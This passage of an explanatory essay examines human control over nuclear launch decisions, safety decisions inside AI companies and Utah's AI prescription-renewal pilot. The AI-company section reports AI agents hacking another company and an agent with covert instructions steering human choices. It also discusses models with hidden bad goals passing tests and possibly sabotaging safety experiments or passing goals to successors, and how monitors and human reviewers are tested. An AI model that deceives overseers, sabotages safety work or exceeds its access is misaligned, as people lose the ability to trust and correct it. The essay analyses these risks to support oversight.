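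These results are disturbing, but they don't show how likely an AI is to start a nuclear war. Twenty-one games is a small sample, the models were playing a game in which nobody could die, and newer models may behave differently. We would also need to know how people play the same game before concluding that the models are more aggressive than people. No government has proposed giving a chatbot control of its missiles, so the study matters more for the advice step. A model that never considers backing down would give poor options to a president with five minutes to choose.

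### The case for automatic retaliation

Some strategists think that keeping people in the decision to launch is dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that an attack would bring retaliation. If the enemy could kill the leaders, or strike before they had time to decide, it might think it could attack safely.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system that could detect an attack and direct US forces according to responses chosen in advance. They pointed to hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, which shorten the time between detecting an attack and being hit.

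In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic nuclear launch system that people in the West often call the "Dead Hand". According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviets considered a fully automatic system but built one that kept people in it. Leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and test whether the links to the high command still worked. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could send up command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

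The best argument for Perimeter is that automating retaliation could give leaders more time to judge whether a warning is real. A leader who receives an uncertain warning may feel he has to launch before incoming missiles destroy his own. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can wait for confirmation.

This argument supports a system that acts after nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a satellite signal. It doesn't support Lowther and McGiffin's more ambitious proposal, in which a machine might respond when an attack is detected. Such a system in Petrov's bunker could have started the war it was supposed to deter. Perimeter also deterred less than it might have because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

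A state can also guarantee retaliation without leaving the decision to a machine by keeping nuclear-armed submarines at sea. They are very hard to find, so the state can absorb a first strike and still respond hours or days later. This is less reassuring for a state that has few submarines or fears losing contact with them.

Automatic retaliation also poses an unusual problem for the argument that whoever relies on a machine is still accountable for it. The leaders who activated a fully automatic system would be responsible for doing so, but if it launched by mistake, they and most of the people to whom they owed an explanation might be dead. Accountability after the event is therefore a weak safeguard, and the case for human control depends mainly on whether people make a mistaken launch less likely.

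### Approval without time to judge

Short decision times are a reason to doubt that humans are in control, as well as a reason to replace them. Suppose an adviser tells the president that a system has detected an attack with high confidence and recommends the second of three options, and that the president has four minutes to decide. He can refuse, but he can't examine the data, question the people who built the system or wait for better evidence, so he has little basis for refusing. If he approves the launch, he does so without really judging whether it is right, which falls short of meaningful human control.

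AI could give the president more or less time to decide whether to launch. If software cut the time needed to assess a warning from five minutes to two, the president would have three more minutes to think. But the military might plan around the faster assessment and expect a faster decision, especially if its rivals were doing the same. The Arms Control Association expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgement. I think this is likely between competing militaries, though they could choose to use the technology differently.

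War on the Rocks argues that requiring a human in the loop is too simple a safeguard. It proposes borrowing from civil nuclear regulation. States would set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch and then assess whether their whole system, including its AI and human operators, stayed below it.

A more accurate warning system could raise the risk of an accidental nuclear launch if its operators trust it too much. As an example with invented figures, suppose a system produces one serious false alarm every ten years and the people who check it wrongly accept 1 in 100 of them. The chance of an accidental launch is then 1 in 1,000 each year. If a better system halves the number of false alarms, but its operators come to trust it and wrongly accept 1 in 20, the annual chance rises to 1 in 400, even though a person still approves every launch.

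Nobody knows the real failure rates for nuclear launch decisions. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps fail because they have records of many pumps. There are no comparable records of leaders responding to apparent nuclear attacks, and errors caused by an enemy trying to deceive the system would not occur at random, as pump failures do. A numerical limit on failures could still help compare two designs, but a state could also use a doubtful estimate to declare a dangerous system safe.

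Another approach is to remove the deadline. The Arms Control Association recommends moving away from plans that require prompt retaliation. It also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Although firebreaks are automated, they can only block actions. If one wrongly blocks an action, people can still decide what to do next if they have time.

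### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other states, voluntarily and without harming their security, how they will put this into practice.

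The resolution, which is not legally binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic joined six nuclear-armed states in voting against. Mennesson and Harjani report the reasons several nuclear-armed states gave.

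| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other major nuclear powers |
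| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond command systems and differences in how states manage and disclose those systems |
| India | Abstained | None reported |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had jointly endorsed human control in 2022, and the resolution quotes French and British policy, so these votes do not imply support for letting machines launch nuclear weapons. Their complaint about the text is partly fair. The resolution mentions that AI might help to verify disarmament but omits benefits for command systems, such as catching a false alarm that a tired officer would miss.

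The United States objected more broadly to a different resolution, on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the United States' warning about "creating a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. This concern may help explain its position on both resolutions, but it was not the stated reason for opposing resolution 80/23.

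The resolution also calls for more than a promise about who gives the order. It covers command, control and communications as a whole, including the warning and advice that come before a decision. A state could intend to have its president make every launch decision and still not want other countries asking how its warning software works.

### Two understandings between the United States and China

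At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries attending endorsed human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that China did not sign and that the organisers had not invited Russia.

Two months later, on 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on the importance of keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is the White House's, and BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The statement names nuclear weapons and requires control, which makes it clearer than most diplomatic language on AI. But it covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a president who relied entirely on a machine's assessment of an attack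 could still claim to comply.

French and British policy goes further by also keeping people in control of actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision. That would cover much of the warning and advice in the chain above, although people could disagree about which actions are "critical".

Donald Trump and Xi reached a second understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on television the next day. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.

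Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* noted that Bessent did not make clear whether the United States and China had agreed on a written mechanism. Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. China's account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

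Bessent also didn't say that the understanding was specifically about nuclear weapons. In the same interview, he mentioned a separate discussion about limiting the growth of nuclear arsenals, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration in Shenzhen, reproduced in Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026). In it, they state that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they don't mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

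A nuclear launch is surely a "major military operation", so Bessent's version implicitly covers it. It also covers conventional operations, which the 2024 statement did not. But requiring a human to be "involved" is weaker than requiring one to be in control. An officer who has thirty seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation is involved in the launch, and so is a technician who maintains the software.

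The two governments may still make this more precise. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected their new AI dialogue to include exchanging best practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. That channel could help in a crisis like Petrov's if it let one side check quickly whether an alarm was real and leaders had enough time to use it.

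### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

Companies that supply AI to armed forces can try to limit its use. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense insisted on being able to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department said that it had no interest in either but that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates. In late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Anthropic's reasoning is relevant to nuclear launch decisions, although the dispute was not about them. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons,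 but he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His objection would therefore not apply to a sufficiently reliable system.

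## Safety decisions inside AI companies

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense was about what a customer could do with a finished model. Before a model reaches any customer, someone at the company has to decide whether to train it, whether to stop if it behaves badly along the way, and whether it is safe to release.

People who think advanced AI could endanger humanity see these decisions as existential in the same sense as a nuclear launch. They worry about loss of control, in which a company builds a system that is more capable than its staff, pursues goals they didn't intend and can't be switched off. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* realising in 2023 that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that if AI takes over AI research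 as quickly as current trends suggest, it will probably kill everyone. Others reject such fears, including Donald Trump, who called them "a hoax", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

As with nuclear launches, there is no record of catastrophes to consult, but companies can learn from smaller failures. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

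When people decide to restrict an AI model, it can be hard to tell how much work they have stopped. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week. But researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline, and the total amount of training in the work OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

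### How much of the work AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where it works without any human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main results:

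- At AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close human direction: more than 90 per cent of the work.
- At AL4, where AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises: 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.
- At AL5: none of the work that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack and other internal work records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries risk.

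The 26 per cent figure is not a share of decisions, because under the scale's definition of AL4, people still correct the AI's course and approve its output. The figure also doesn't measure how important each task is, so the remaining 74 per cent could include every important safety decision or none of them.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems, but it does not measure this directly. The closest evidence is its analysis of what its coding agents write. OpenAI sorted their output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is only partly reassuring, because a recommendation to start a training run may take one sentence, while the code for the run takes thousands of lines.

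By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this figure counts running time, so it doesn't mean the agents did the work of three extra researchers. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

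Both companies reported these figures about themselves, and outside checks have so far been only partial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The estimate supports the claim that AI is doing important work, but it covers only speed and doesn't establish who makes the decisions.

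Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

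### Which decisions stay with people

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of who makes these decisions. It comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that has tested companies' monitoring systems. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI research and development to AI agents, which they divide into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. From public sources, they infer that companies have delegated most of the work and are quickly delegating its review, while decision-making is the least delegated.

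They also distinguish direction-setting, which means choosing research questions and experiments, from authorisation, which means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. Such steps include starting a costly training run, releasing a model or weakening oversight of AI agents. AI is closer to taking over direction-setting. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person set only the overall direction.

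Authorisation still comes from senior people, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. The paper's summary presents the 26 per cent figure as meaning that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI, but the paper later says that people still control the consequential ones.

Pistillo and colleagues call a decision non-delegable if a company commits to having humans make it. They find it unclear which decisions companies treat this way. Anthropic, for example, wrote in a November 2026 filing for its planned share offering that it was considering human review and approval of "certain decisions", but it had not said which. OpenAI's statement that people "still" decide describes its current practice, which a company could change without breaking any promise.

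Even a clear promise by an AI company would be weaker than the other grounds for a non-delegable decision, because a company can usually rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. A hospital, by contrast, can't release itself from a duty that a court has imposed.

The paper proposes that companies disclose a list of the decisions they reserve, but doesn't say exactly which decisions should be on it. It suggests candidates such as large training runs, deploying a model inside the company, and shutting down agents. Epoch AI's existing catalogue of research tasks would not be enough for this, because it includes decisions such as which experiment to run next but leaves out whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents.

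It is odd to reserve every decision to shut down an AI agent for people. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A machine with the authority to stop the run could have acted sooner, and people could have restarted the run if the alarm was false. But an AI system with that authority might also stop research that would expose its own faults. A company could let machines stop most work but require a person's approval to stop safety tests.

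### Telling judgement from rubber-stamping

A list of decisions reserved for people would be of little use if they approved whatever AI proposed. Pistillo and colleagues cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who in 1997 distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A chief executive who signs every release recommendation has formal authority, but the AI system that writes the recommendations may have real authority.

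There is some evidence that this could happen. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), by three Anthropic researchers, describes a trial in which an AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86 per cent of the time, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Measuring the agent's influence would also require knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway. Anthropic has also warned that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

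The paper proposes planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones people override. For example, a company might send its safety committee a recommendation to release a model, citing a test result that doesn't support the release. If the committee approves the release, it probably has not examined the evidence. The paper proposes a similar test for routine review, in which a company plants flaws, such as a hidden weakness in code, and measures how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

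US regulators already require tests in other fields that use cases with known answers. Airport security officers see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must analyze samples whose results the testers already know. Apollo has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

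The test would be harder to run for major safety decisions than for luggage. An airport officer sees thousands of bags, while a company may decide on only a few large training runs a year. Suppose a company plants five flawed proposals and its committee catches four. The committee's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 30 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Planting more would give a better estimate, but the committee might expect them and read more carefully than usual. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate what the committee would normally catch.

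The share of flawed proposals that people override can also mislead on its own, because a committee that rejected everything would get a perfect score. A company would also need to report how many sound proposals the committee rejected. The test works best for mistakes in evidence. If the dispute is about how much risk to the public is acceptable, there may be no agreed answer to judge the committee against.

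The paper's last measure for authorisation is a record of every case in which an AI agent made a decision reserved for people. This would show when an agent had ignored the limits, but only if the company noticed it.

### Why companies delegate

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI because doing so speeds up the work. People then become the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this law, if a part that takes a share *p* of the total time can't be made faster, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*p* times as fast.

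The same law explains why pressure to delegate safety decisions may grow. Suppose a company takes 26 weeks to develop a model and one week to decide whether to release it. The decision takes less than 4 per cent of the total time, so automating it would save little time. If AI cuts development to three weeks, the same decision takes a quarter of the total, and a competitor that skips it gains an advantage.

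Companies also have more records of AI activity than people can read. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. Its automated system flagged about 100,000 records of their work each week and passed about 50 to people. If each flagged record took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take more than 400 full-time staff. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the share flagged that there were 50 to 100 million records a week in total. Reading 50 million at the same rate would take more than 200,000 staff.

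Automated checking can cover more than human checking. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action by agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. OpenAI says an automated researcher could also work on safety, including how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

These are good arguments for having AI do and review much of the work. They are much weaker arguments for giving it authority over a release, because a company makes few such decisions and can spend a week on each unless competition prevents it. The companies themselves don't argue for giving AI that authority. OpenAI says the decision whether to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising while people retain control over direction.

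### When AI judges its successors

The main objection is that an AI system involved in these decisions would be helping to judge the safety of its own successors. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company can't reliably tell whether a model has the goals the company intended. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that Anthropic researchers had trained to have bad goals. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if a model like that helped to build and test the next one, it could pass on its goals and hide the evidence. The next model would be more capable and better placed to do the same. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, astrangeattractor similarly warns that AI systems could sabotage safety experiments or corrupt the training of future models.

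Shared blind spots would be enough to support the objection, even if AI systems had no hidden plans. Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they miss the same faults. A model may well share weaknesses with a successor built from similar data and methods.

Having a person make the release decision only partly solves this problem. AI agents already help to create safety tests and to summarise and analyse the results, so a chief executive who relies on their summaries may never see a worrying result. To have meaningful control, she would need some evidence that didn't come through the system being tested or closely related models.

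The people who decide also have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was assessing it, and delaying a model could cost the company a great deal. Its scaling policy includes a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress. The company said in its November filing that it might soon meet this threshold, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought it already had. McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said the company would publish its own assessment in the following weeks.

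## Utah's trial of AI prescribing

Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets out in advance the steps by which doctors will stop approving each prescription renewal. The pilot is a rare case of a government planning to give a machine final authority. AI companies say that people still make their most important safety decisions, and the companies have set no date for changing that. Utah has come closer to setting one for prescriptions.

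### A promise not to enforce

Utah allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but it has promised not to enforce that rule against Doctronic, whose AI system has no licence. The promise takes the form of a "regulatory mitigation agreement", in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against one company, for one service and for a limited time. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can sign these agreements with companies that want to test AI. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office cannot do this without the agency that regulates the industry, which for prescriptions is the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL).

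The parties signed Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, although its title still includes the word "draft". In it, the division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The division also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, provided the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient. The agreement excuses the system from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records available to each patient, although Doctronic agrees to log every decision point.

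An injured patient can still sue Doctronic, and the company has agreed to protect the two state bodies against claims arising from its work. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes similar terms in Utah's later pilots, whose agreements shield nobody from liability. They also leave unchanged the professional standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution the law expects of a competent practitioner. A court could therefore compare an AI's prescription with what a careful doctor would have done, even though the state has agreed not to penalise the company for not involving a doctor.

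### How a renewal works

Doctronic must first tell the patient that she is dealing with generative AI and how to complain to the state. The agreement then describes these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification service.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the system reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
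3. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If the dose or schedule has changed, it passes the case to a physician.
4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
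6. The pharmacist sees that the prescription came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician. The list of about 190 permitted drugs also leaves out injectables and short courses of antibiotics. But when the parties signed it, the list included some dangerous medicines, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

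The system does not approve every request. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter asked it to renew a normally eligible prescription and ended up on a video call with a doctor instead. The reporter had refilled the prescription recently, so the refusal may have been sensible.

### The first 250 patients

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Physicians approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and review them afterwards for the next 1,000. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

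Axios and Becker's Hospital Review, both relying on Politico, reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while Drug Topics (2026) said it would be the first 250 requests. The signed agreement bases the number on total patients, and its review rules do not mention drug classes.

The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so checking 250 prescriptions in each would mean checking at least 2,250. The rule as signed requires only 250 in total, and renewing a laxative counts as much towards that number as renewing a blood thinner. Doctors could therefore complete the first phase having checked hardly any of the riskiest renewals.

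Even if none of 250 patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 1 in 80. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases came to harm, it could still be as high as about 1 in 400. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score.

### "Without a doctor"

Many reports implied that doctors had already left the process. In July, Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) reported that Utah had let an AI "renew prescriptions without a doctor". Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* used the phrase "without human oversight". The state had encouraged this reading in January, when its press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), announced that Doctronic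 would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills".

These descriptions fit the later phases. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an update in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in phase one and that a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. In October 2026, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a doctor still had to approve each renewal. Origo's account is second-hand, so it is reasonable evidence of the pilot's status but not proof.

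If it is right, the pilot spent about ten months in a phase meant for 250 patients. Either few people used the pilot or the state kept doctors in place longer than the agreement required. The agreement's initial 12 months ended in late October 2026, and Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year. Without an extension or a new agreement, the later phases have no legal basis.

### Five months of results

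The five-month results that TechTarget reported are easier to compare as counts out of 100 requests, rounded to whole numbers.

| What the system did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6, wanting more information |
| Passed the case to a physician (28) | 19 | 9, finding the system too cautious |

The system and the physician therefore agreed in about 85 cases out of 100. The nine unnecessary referrals waste a doctor's time and make patients wait, but the six renewals without enough information could injure someone. The state said it welcomed too much caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

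Origo cautions that the figures rest on a limited number of cases and on reports from the participating doctors. If there were 250 requests, for example, the system would have recommended renewal in 180 of them, and a measured agreement rate of 91 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 86 to 94 per cent. The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, which would benefit if the pilot moved on to the next phase.

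Doctronic analysed the disagreements too, and rated none of the reported cases as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". By spring, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The 91 per cent figure lacked this comparison. If the claim is correct, some of the disagreement with the AI may be ordinary variation between doctors. But the slides give no numbers, and two doctors can agree because the same information is missing from both their screens. The slides also report that an independent evaluation has begun, which should provide stronger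 evidence than the company's own review.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill needs a clinical assessment, and warned that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

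The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to review the results as they came in. They wrote that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before phase two, but did not say how they would judge that.

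The board's main fear was that an AI would authorise refills without a doctor's assessment. The state replied accurately that this was not happening in phase one, but that did not resolve the objection, because it will happen in phase two. The state also said that the AI must carry out an assessment like a doctor's, covering side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The board could reasonably doubt that it would do this well. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that patients who come in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then works out whether the drug caused it. A chatbot can ask about headaches, but it would also have to judge whether the drug caused them.

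In May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) similarly objected that prescription renewal is not an administrative exercise that the state can safely treat as low risk.

### Compared with what?

The state made its best argument two weeks after replying to the board, in a memo on whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full health record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The company relies on Surescripts, which shows the medicines a patient has collected but not blood tests, a new diagnosis, or a hospital's advice to stop a drug. The office still decided against a strict requirement. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and ask those who declined both why.

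The office reasoned that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may clear a queue of requests with little attention to each. In an emergency, a Utah pharmacist can already supply many medicines without the prescriber's approval, for up to 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. If people are rubber-stamping renewals, a system that questions every patient could be an improvement. The board described in its letter what a renewal should involve, but most patients may not get that. According to the memo, however, there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals.

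It also concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors can see the patient or may know her history, and that full records matter most for long-term illness, which Doctronic deals with. The office replies that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records would matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the memo's own examples of kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins, since metformin and several statins are on the list.

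The office also proposed tighter rules. Doctronic would remove flecainide. It would also ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before every refill and require them to see a physician after about 90 days. According to the later slides, the state removed one drug and improved the requirements on health records.

Supporters of the pilot also argue that too few patients can see a doctor in time. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks, and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. The office's memo cites an estimate that about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, who expects up to 40 per cent of today's providers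 to retire by 2035. Doctronic also charged less at launch for a renewal ($4) than for a video visit with one of its doctors ($39).

The memo links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. That figure is little help in estimating how many lives faster renewals would save, since many people stop taking a drug because they forget, can't afford it or dislike its side effects. Drug Topics adds that many patients learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, and that some have no internet access.

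In spring, the state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left measuring most of them to the later phases. It may therefore have to decide whether to stop requiring doctors' approval before it knows how much the service benefits patients.

### Who pays for a bad renewal?

Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its system, but its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", according to the office's memo. The terms also denied creating a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under these terms, a patient who had paid $4 for each of two 90-day renewals could have recovered at most $200, even if the drug had put her in hospital. A court might have refused to enforce the terms, but a patient reading them could easily have concluded that she had no claim.

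The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its later slides list changes "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. This supports Stanford scholar Michelle Mello's criticism of the contract. The agreement preserved patients' legal remedies against the company but did not stop the company from trying to limit them in its own terms. The state now lists Mello as an adviser on healthcare AI.

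Another problem is that the agreement lets a doctor be named as the prescriber on a renewal without taking any other part in it. The state won't discipline the doctor for lending their name, but an injured patient might still sue them. In the later phases, the doctor could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a renewal they never saw.

### First prescriptions for acne

Holland & Knight describes three more pilots that Utah announced on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults in much the same way as Doctronic. Expect Fitness will use a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and draft home exercise plans for them. In the first phase, licensed professionals will check both systems' work before it reaches patients.

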